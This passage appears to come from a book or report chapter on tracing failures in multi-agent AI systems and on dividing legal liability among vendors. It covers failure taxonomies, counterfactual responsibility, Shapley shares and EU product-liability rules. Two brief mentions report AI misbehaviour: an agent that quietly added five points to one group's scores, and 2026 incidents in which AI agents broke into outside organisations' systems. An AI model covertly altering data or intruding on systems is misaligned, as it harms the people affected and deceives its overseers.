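The Tempe investigation took 20 months and the Kenwood one took weeks, which would be impractical for every wrong rejection email. Researchers have therefore tried to classify failures from the written records of AI agents at work. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied 150 such records closely and identified 14 types of failure in three groups:

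- System design problems include agents that ignore the task's requirements, repeat steps or don't know when to stop.
- Misalignment between agents includes withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification.
- Verification problems include stopping too early and checking the result badly or not at all.

Trained annotators agreed well on these labels, with a kappa of 0.88 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The researchers then used a language model to label a much larger set of over 1,600 records from seven systems. System design problems were the largest group, a little over two-fifths of the failures.

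In one published example, a supervising agent repeatedly fails to log in to an account because it uses the wrong kind of username. Another agent has the instructions, which require a phone number, but doesn't pass this on, and the supervisor doesn't ask. Either agent could have prevented the failure, so the labels "withheld information" and "failed to ask for clarification" both fit the record.

The taxonomy is useful for deciding what to fix. If most of an employer's failures involve ignored messages, a more accurate ranking model won't help much. But the labels describe what went wrong, not who should have prevented it. "Ignored another agent's input" would describe the missed cancellation at Kenwood reasonably well, yet the remedy could be a better-trained principal or a better-designed message.

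### Naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, tried to trace task failures to their source. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains records of failed tasks from 127 systems of language-model agents. Human annotators marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed.

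The researchers gave language models the records and asked them to find the same agent and step. One method showed the model the whole record at once, another went through it step by step, and a third repeatedly halved the record to locate the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

Later methods improved on this quickly. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025) had a model infer a hidden cause, propose a correction and predict what would have happened next. The method found the right step in about 47% of the records from automatically built systems and 29% of those from a more complex system built by hand. Those results could save an engineer a lot of searching, but they shouldn't decide a lawsuit against a company. The model also only predicts the effect of its correction, which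 could be tested by rerunning the task with the correction in place.

The definition attributes a failure to one decisive step, a limit that higher accuracy wouldn't remove. In some failures, correcting either of two steps would have been enough, and the earlier one counts as decisive. In the login example, that would put the blame on whichever agent had the first chance to speak. In other failures, only correcting two steps together would have helped, so no single step is decisive.

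A record of the task may also begin too late to include the decisions behind a failure. The recording of the Uber car's last drive could show the changing labels and the pause, but Uber had decided to switch off Volvo's automatic braking and remove the second operator before the trip. At Kenwood, the decision to send unreviewed alerts to principals came long before the alert.

### When removing one cause changes nothing

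The usual way to test for a cause is to ask whether the harm would have happened without it. This "but-for" test can miss causes when each would have been enough on its own. Suppose a coach at Kenwood had also called the police. Either the principal's call or the coach's would have brought them, so neither call would count as a cause under the test.

A standard repair is to look for a *contingency*, a set of other changes that leaves the outcome as it was but makes the part in question decisive. If the coach hadn't called, the police would still have come, and then the principal's call would have made the difference. The principal's call therefore counts as a cause. The degree of responsibility is

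*ρ* = 1 ÷ (1 + *κ*)

where *κ* is the smallest number of other changes needed. For each of the two calls it is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = ½. A cause that passes the but-for test needs no other changes, so it gets 1.

*FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to systems that recommend films and products. In its main example, nine routes each suggest up to 200 films for one user. A fixed formula combines the suggestions and keeps the best 200, and a ranking model chooses ten of those to show. The model ranked *Mary Poppins* 15th, so the user never saw it.

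One of the routes hadn't suggested *Mary Poppins*, and switching it off alone made no difference. But with three particular other routes off, its support for competing films kept *Mary Poppins* out of the top 200. Switching it off as well let the film through, and the film finished sixth. The route's responsibility was therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = ¼.

Before each audit, the reviewers write what the paper calls an accountability contract. It specifies the disputed outcome, the parts under review, who owns them, the one alternative setting allowed for each, and which later stages must run again. Those stages must be rerun because switching off a route changes what the combining formula and the ranking model receive, and reusing their old outputs would mean testing a system that could never exist. FunnelAudit then runs every combination of settings (2⁹ = 512 for nine routes) and produces a certificate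 that another auditor can check.

The researchers audited 258,809 cases in which a user had later interacted positively with an item, such as buying it or rating it highly. The audit did not cover the ranking model. At least one part was responsible in only 4% to 16% of cases, depending on the data and the combining method. In the other cases, no permitted combination of settings made any part decisive. Switching off one part at a time found only 0.4% to 7.5% of the findings of responsibility, and the rest depended on changing other parts too.

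The findings also depended heavily on how the system combined the routes. Even when two combining methods gave different results for whether the user saw the item in at most 2.4% of cases, the routes identified as responsible could differ considerably. On average, between 21% and 54% of the routes identified under either method were identified under only one. An employer could change how its agent combines a score with other information and find that responsibility had moved to another supplier, even though the rejections were almost the same.

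Li and colleagues checked more than nine million outcomes with separately written software and reproduced all of them. The calculations are therefore trustworthy for their systems, which give the same output every time, but an agent built on a language model may not be as consistent. The number of combinations also doubles with each added part. A responsibility of ¼ that depends on switching off three working parts seems a weak reason to impose a duty on anyone. The method is more convincing when only a few parts have to be switched off and this could plausibly happen.

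### Dividing 100 failures between two parts

A regulator often cares more about a pattern of failures than about one case. Suppose an employer finds 100 wrongful rejections and reruns them. Fixing only the scoring model would have prevented 40, fixing only the agent 30, and fixing both 90. The other 10 had some other cause.

The failures prevented by each repair alone add up to 70, so 20 of the 90 preventable failures remain unassigned. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, is one way to assign them. It averages the number of failures each repair prevents over every possible order of repairs. Repairing the scoring model prevents 40 failures if the employer does it first, and another 90 − 30 = 60 if the employer has already repaired the agent.

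Scoring model's share = ½ × 40 + ½ × 60 = 50

Agent's share = ½ × 30 + ½ × (90 − 40) = 40

The shares add up to 90, and each part receives half of the 20 extra failures. The method splits these failures evenly because its rules treat equally necessary contributions the same, so the split doesn't show which firm behaved worse.

The simplest reading of the 20 cases is that they needed both repairs. In the provisional-score problem, for example, applicants can still get early rejections if the scoring firm marks scores as provisional but the agent ignores the mark, or if the agent would obey the mark but the firm never sends it. Under a one-at-a-time test, neither firm would be responsible for these cases, while under the rule used in FunnelAudit, each would have a responsibility of ½.

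The totals alone can't establish that exactly 20 failures needed both repairs. Both patterns in this table give the same totals of 40, 30 and 90, and therefore the same shares:

| What would have prevented the failure | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the scoring model's repair | 40 | 30 |
| Only the agent's repair | 30 | 20 |
| Either repair by itself | 0 | 10 |
| Both repairs together, but neither alone | 20 | 30 |
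| Neither | 10 | 10 |

The 20 is the number of failures that needed both repairs minus the number that either repair could have prevented. To find those two numbers, the employer has to compare the reruns case by case. The two kinds of failure justify different duties. Where either repair is enough, a regulator could assign it to whichever firm can do it more cheaply, and might ask the other for a backup if the harm is serious. Where both repairs are necessary, a duty on only one firm prevents none of the failures.

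In pattern A, a law that required only the scoring firm to repair its product would leave 50 preventable failures, 30 that needed only the agent's repair and 20 that needed both repairs. The scoring firm's Shapley share is 50, but it could prevent only 40 failures alone, so a penalty based on that share would partly depend on the agent firm's inaction. Each firm could have a duty to make its own half of the change, such as sending the mark or obeying it. But someone has to discover that both halves are needed. A party that can run both products is well suited to do this, and it would need test access from the suppliers.

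The shares also depend on what counts as a repair. Suppose the agent's repair were a careful human review of every rejection, which would prevent 80 of the failures by itself. If both repairs together still prevented 90, the scoring model's share would fall from 50 to ½ × 40 + ½ × (90 − 80) = 25, and the agent's would rise to 65. The agent firm could fairly object that its share had grown because someone had thought of a more powerful safeguard, even though nobody had changed the scoring model or found a new fault in the agent.

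The result also depends on how the parts are counted. In pattern A, suppose the agent consists of two modules from different suppliers, and its repair works only if both are repaired. The 20 shared failures now need three repairs, so each part gets a third of them. The scoring model's share drops from 50 to about 46.7, and the two modules get about 21.7 each. A company could therefore slightly reduce another firm's share by dividing its own product into more parts. To prevent this, the parties should agree on the parts and the permitted repairs before they see the results, as the contract in FunnelAudit requires.

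### What the records must contain

To calculate these shares, the employer has to run each of the 100 cases in four ways: unchanged, with only the first part repaired, with only the second repaired, and with both repaired. It needs the applicant's original data, the score, the threshold, the agent's instructions, every reply from an outside tool, and the version of each model, all under one identifier. The logging rules in the EU AI Act don't guarantee such an identifier. The suppliers also have to keep the old versions running, because the employer can't rerun a case on a retired model, even if the log names it.

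If the agent doesn't always make the same decision, one rerun isn't enough. Ten reruns of each arrangement would take 100 × 4 × 10 = 4,000 runs. The cases should include successes too, since a repair can cause new failures. In the earlier example of an agent that quietly added five points to one group's scores, correcting the scoring model made the results unfair, which a test on past failures alone might have missed.

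A sample of 100 also leaves considerable uncertainty. If the employer drew the 100 failures at random from thousands and found pattern A, the true figure for the 20 would probably lie between 12 and 28 per 100. That may be accurate enough to show that the firms need to cooperate, but not to divide a bill to the nearest percentage point.

Someone must also know what the repaired output should have been. In Tempe the correct output was clear, because Herzberg was a pedestrian. For an applicant with a score of 58, the employer may need several experienced recruiters to judge the CV, and they may disagree. The share assigned to the scoring model would then depend partly on whose judgement replaced the score.

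The two incidents had very different records. Uber gave investigators the car's data and a playback of its sensor information, so they could trace the software's decisions to a tenth of a second. They also had video of Vasquez's face and her streaming records, which contradicted her statement that she had been looking at the car's tablet. At Kenwood, the alert and its cancellation had exact times, but the account of how the principal missed the message was the principal's own. The schools said they had trained administrators in person, but The Baltimore Banner reports that they gave the inspector general no attendance logs to prove it. An investigator with good software logs would still have to guess what the people between the systems did.

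### Cause and fault

A party can contribute to harm without being at fault. Herzberg's decision to cross was a but-for cause of the crash, and the NTSB listed it as a factor. But its investigators also concluded that Uber should have expected people to cross there, and Uber had trained its operators for it. Legal fault depends on what someone knew, what they could reasonably have done and what they owed other people, which a table of reruns does not show.

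The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent more of them, not to assign fault or liability, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Companies therefore have less reason to hide useful facts from its investigators. FunnelAudit's certificates similarly identify a technical cause under agreed assumptions and leave blame and remedies to whoever commissioned the review.

A court may still find a causal share useful as evidence. If repairing the scoring model would have prevented none of the failures, it would be hard to argue that a defect in the model caused them. But a share of 50 out of 90 doesn't mean the scoring firm should pay five-ninths of the damages, and the rules on shared liability may make one firm pay everything. As in the provisional-score example, a written warning from the scoring firm would shift most of the fault to an agent firm that ignored it,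 but it wouldn't change the result of any rerun, so the shares would still be 50 and 40.

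## Who should pay for harm, and how liability changes conduct

A liability rule determines who compensates an injured person. It also affects what companies do beforehand, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it.

Suppose a hospital buys a triage model from one firm and a booking agent from another. The model reads referral letters and scores each patient's urgency, and when the clinic is overbooked, the agent cancels the appointments with the lowest scores. The model underrates a patient with early signs of heart disease, and the agent cancels his appointment. He then has a heart attack that treatment would have prevented, and his losses come to €100,000. (The hospital might well be liable too, but the arithmetic is simpler without it.)

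### Who could have prevented it most cheaply

A common economic test places liability on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes it from Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law. Suppose the triage firm could prevent all such injuries by paying doctors €60,000 a year to check low scores, and the agent firm could prevent them by spending €40,000 a year on phone calls to patients before it cancels. Either precaution is enough on its own, so the test makes the agent firm liable. If a court held the triage firm liable instead, patients would be just as safe, but prevention would cost €20,000 a year more.

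The test works less well when neither precaution is enough alone. Suppose the hospital would otherwise expect four such injuries a year:

| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €0 | €400,000 | €400,000 |
| Triage firm only | €60,000 | €250,000 | €310,000 |
| Agent firm only | €40,000 | €200,000 | €240,000 |
| Both | €100,000 | €50,000 | €150,000 |

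The total is lowest when both firms take precautions. But if only the agent firm is liable, the triage firm gains nothing by spending €60,000 on precautions, and the total stays at €240,000. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that when several parties can each reduce the harm, any party that isn't liable will tend to invest too little.

Dividing damages in fixed shares may not solve the problem. Once the agent firm takes precautions, the triage firm can prevent another €150,000 of harm by spending €60,000 on its own precaution. If the triage firm pays half of all damages, the precaution saves it €75,000 and is worthwhile. If it pays only 30%, it saves €45,000 and won't take the precaution. Its Shapley share could also be too small.

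A negligence rule gives better incentives here, because a firm that took reasonable care owes nothing. If the agent firm is careful and the triage firm isn't, the triage firm pays for the whole €200,000 of expected harm, so it has good reason to spend €60,000. However, the court has to know what reasonable care would have been, which requires roughly the information in the table. And if both firms are careful, patients bear the remaining €50,000. Strict liability, under which a firm pays even if it was careful, would compensate them, but it brings back the problem of shares.

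The firms could also correct a bad rule by contract. If only the agent firm were liable, it could pay the triage firm €60,000 for the extra checks and save €150,000 in damages. But the hospital bought the two products separately, so the two firms may have no contract with each other.

### One injury under different rules

Suppose a court finds the triage firm 60% at fault and the agent firm 40%. Under sole liability, the law makes one firm pay for everything. Under proportional liability, each pays its own share. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full amount from either firm, and the firm that pays can usually try to recover the other's share. In some American states, only a defendant with most of the fault can owe the full amount.

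The rules differ most when one firm can't pay. This table gives the amount the patient recovers:

| Rule | Both firms can pay | Triage firm is bankrupt | Agent firm is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage firm solely liable | €100,000 | €0 | €100,000 |
| Agent firm solely liable | €100,000 | €100,000 | €0 |
| Proportional | €100,000 | €40,000 | €60,000 |
| Joint and several | €100,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
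| Joint and several for majority fault only | €100,000 | €40,000 | €100,000 |

Joint and several liability protects the patient best, but it can be harsh on a company that did little wrong. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a wealthy defendant with 1% of the fault can owe $99,000 of a $100,000 loss. The usual defence of the rule is that someone has to bear the risk of a bankrupt defendant, and a company that contributed to the injury is a better choice than the person it injured. The company can also protect itself by checking that its partners are insured, whereas the patient didn't choose either vendor.

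Proportional liability is also hard to apply, because someone must prove each party's share. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) considers a chain in which one company supplies the data, another trains the model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it, and notes that each one's contribution would be hard to prove. It suggests borrowing from American environmental law on cleanup costs, under which each contributor is liable for its share and bears the burden of proving otherwise. That would suit two-stage AI systems, because the vendors hold the logs and old model versions needed to rerun a case.

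It also considers pooled funds like the US vaccine injury fund, which pays roughly 60% of its awards through settlements without a finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A fund could compensate people whose injuries nobody can trace, but it would do little to make either firm more careful unless firms with worse records paid more into it.

Nguyen and colleagues report that in discrimination cases under state law, Colorado's new law on automated decisions allocates fault between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. If each then pays only its own share, a rejected applicant bears the risk that a small vendor cannot pay.

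In American trials a jury often sets each party's percentage of fault, and its members may blame the software, which can't pay. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in two of four cases involving generative AI, such as a scam that used a cloned voice and a loss of data. The participants divided fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the AI's user and the AI itself, then divided it again after learning that an AI system can't legally bear fault.

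In the first round, 36% of participants put some blame on the AI. Some of that blame later moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of those cases, depending on the method of calculation. This shift can make a victim lose a lot of money, because a few American states still follow contributory negligence, under which a victim with any fault recovers nothing. If jurors there decided that the heart patient was 1% at fault for not questioning the cancellation, he would lose the full €100,000. Under comparative negligence, the more common rule, he would lose €1,000.

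Telling the participants about such rules rarely changed their decisions. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest a narrow exception under which companies and people who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care would be jointly and severally liable. The participants judged alone and online, without deliberating as a real jury would. The researchers also didn't ask them to divide fault between two vendors, on the grounds that a developer and a deployer can settle that by contract. That is reasonable for two large companies that deal with each other directly, but less so for the hospital's two vendors.

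### When a weak rule makes the product less safe

Regulators can also require safety in advance, and a rule that applies to only one firm can have the opposite of its intended effect. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a regulator and two firms. A generalist builds a general-purpose technology, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. The game has four steps:

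1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one firm or both.
2. The firms agree how to share the revenue.
3. The generalist develops the technology to safety level *β*₀.
4. The specialist raises this to a final level *β*₁.

Safer products earn more, so revenue is *rβ*₁. The generalist gets a share *δ* and the specialist gets the rest, which makes their profits

*U*(generalist) = *δrβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀²

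*U*(specialist) = (1 − *δ*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

The squared terms mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. If either firm pulls out, both get nothing.

Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are all 1 and the firms share revenue equally. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.5. If the regulator then requires the specialist alone to reach 0.4, safety can fall even though the product already exceeds that level. The generalist can stop investing in safety because the specialist must reach 0.4 without its help.

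| | No rule | Minimum of 0.4 for the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the generalist | 0.25 | 0 |
| Safety added by the specialist | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Generalist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.20 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.04 |

The generalist loses some revenue but saves more in costs. Without the rule, the same strategy would fail, because the specialist would stop at 0.25 and the generalist's profit would fall to 0.125. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and a minimum above 0.5 increases it unless it is so strict that the firms abandon the product.

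Laufer and colleagues proved that, with these squared costs, some minimum backfires however the firms share the revenue, as long as each gets something, but the theorem doesn't show that the effect is large. The table keeps the revenue shares fixed, while in the full game the firms agree on them after hearing the rule. In one of the paper's examples of the full game, a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety only from 0.50 to 0.49.

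Regulating both firms works much better in the model. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Each firm would benefit if both invested more, but neither can trust the other to do so. The law solves this by requiring both to invest more.

The backfiring result depends heavily on the assumption that the specialist can make up for whatever safety the generalist leaves out. That may be realistic if the missing safety is a filter or another round of testing, but it is less realistic if the triage model ignores a symptom and the booking agent sees only the score. A specialist who couldn't reach the minimum alone would withdraw, so the generalist would have to invest to earn anything. The result also concerns minimum standards rather than damages, so it doesn't directly predict the effects of a liability rule.

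The effect doesn't appear in a later model, from Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), in which one provider sells access to several competing firms. The provider invests in safety before it negotiates its fees, so it can charge more for a safer model. Setting a minimum safety level for either the provider or its customers increases investment in safety, although a strict minimum reduces profits and might drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's approach, which simplifies costs and doesn't directly model competition and bargaining.

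The two models still agree that the upstream firm may invest too little without regulation. In Tsoy's model, the provider doesn't capture the full benefit of its investment, and making it liable for accidents changes little because it can pass the cost on through higher fees. Neither paper tests its predictions on real companies, and Tsoy's covers only lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce. This evidence gives regulators reason to avoid weak rules that apply only downstream, but not to assume that such rules always backfire.

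### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, imposes strict liability on the makers of defective products. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers older products. EU countries must write the new rules into national law by 9 December 2026.

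The new directive explicitly counts software as a product. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that develops an AI agent or sells one under its own brand is therefore a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider how the product could foreseeably be affected by other products that people can be expected to use with it, including connected ones. This rule is useful for two-stage systems because a triage firm can't defend its model by assuming that nobody would connect it to a booking agent.

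Suppose the agent firm licenses the triage model and sells the hospital a complete package. If a defect in the model makes the package defective, the patient can claim from both firms. The agent firm is liable as the maker of the product and the triage firm as the maker of a defective component. They are jointly and severally liable, and neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the patient. The amount is not reduced if a third party, such as a careless receptionist, contributed to the injury, but it can be reduced if the patient was at fault.

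Under a special defence, the triage firm doesn't have to pay if it proves that the defect in the package is attributable to the package's design or to the agent firm's instructions. The defence should succeed if the model returned "not enough information" and the agent treated that as "not urgent", but fail if the model gave a patient with chest pain a low score. Cases are harder when the agent firm asked for a single number, which left the model no way to report its uncertainty. The triage firm could blame the instruction, but it would have to prove that the instruction caused the problem, so it has good reason to keep written records of what customers ask for.

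After paying the patient, the agent firm can try to recover money from the triage firm under national law. But if the triage firm was a small company when it put its software on the market, the agent firm can agree with it in advance to give up that right. This helps small suppliers sell to large manufacturers but weakens the suppliers' incentive to prevent defects.

Liability is less clear if the hospital connects two separately purchased products. The agent firm is liable for a defective triage model only if the connection was within its control, which includes having authorised or consented to it. An agent sold with a ready-made connector for outside triage models might meet that condition. The hospital might also count as a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use.

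The injured patient must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

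A further presumption applies if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The patient then has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The patient therefore doesn't need to rerun old versions of both models to divide causal responsibility between them, and the directive in effect gives that work to the companies.

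A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it first sold the product. It can't use that defence if the defect came from an update under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

### Why a rejected applicant gains little

The directive compensates people only for certain kinds of damage:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The patient's heart attack and the earnings he loses because of it | Yes |
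| Family photographs that an agent deletes | Yes |
| A business's customer records that an agent deletes | No |
| Money that a payment agent sends to the wrong account | No |
| A job that an applicant loses because of a faulty score | No |
| Discrimination in itself | No |

The applicant and the patient may have suffered from the same kind of error, in which an agent acted on a score that was too low. But a lost salary counts only if it follows from a covered injury, such as the heart attack. People who use agents can also be left to bear their own financial losses. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned its customers in October that they would bear the losses if they gave their login details to an AI agent.

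An applicant could claim for psychological harm if a doctor recognised it as a medical condition. She would still have to show that the ranking model was defective, which depends on whether it provides the safety people can expect. A court might accept that a triage model's safety includes getting urgency right, but a hiring score is harder to describe as unsafe. She would also have to show that one rejection, perhaps among dozens, led to her illness.

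The directive leaves her other rights intact. She can use data protection law or national discrimination law, and EU equality law already shifts the burden of proof to the employer once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination. But those facts may be in the scoring firm's records, and the firm isn't her prospective employer. American applicants face a similar difficulty, which is why *Mobley v. Workday* depends on treating the vendor as the employer's agent.

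### The rules the EU withdrew

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law for some of these cases, the AI Liability Directive, which would have adapted national fault rules to AI. It would have helped claimants get evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. According to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*, the directive was meant to fill gaps left by product liability, including discrimination.

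In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive. ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* quotes the Commission's reason as "no foreseeable agreement". Axel Voss, the German conservative responsible for the proposal in the European Parliament, told Euronews (2025) that the withdrawal would lead to legal uncertainty and a patchwork of 27 national systems. The technology industry argued that the new Product Liability Directive already covered the matter.

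In July 2025 the Parliament published a study that supported neither the industry's position nor the withdrawn proposal. The study found both directives inadequate for high-risk AI and called for a separate strict liability law, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action* reports that the committee decided in December not to challenge the withdrawal in court. National law therefore still governs claims based on a company's fault.

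The dispute resumed after incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems. On 22 October that year the Parliament debated AI governance, and the parties that support the Commission's president split over liability. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the directive's withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for it to be brought back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted AI companies to be liable in the same way as the maker of a phone charger that explodes. She also wanted the law to cover testing and development, which would include harm caused before a product goes on sale.

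Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. She also argued that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Commissioner Jozef Síkela said that the Commission had supported the directive but national governments were reluctant. He added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability.

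Kokalari's argument is stronger on prevention than on compensation, which the AI Act leaves to other laws. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the Act, made the same point about compensation in an interview that Soares cites, and added that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims. Kokalari's concern about competitiveness is harder to assess. A new law would add costs, but Voss argued that companies would also benefit from one set of rules instead of 27.

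Even if the old proposal were revived, the rejected applicant would probably still have to show that the scoring firm or the employer had done something wrong, not merely that her score was too low, because the proposal adapted rules on fault. Its right to evidence might help her more, since a court could order a company to produce her score and its test results. That evidence might also be enough for her to bring an ordinary discrimination claim against the employer.
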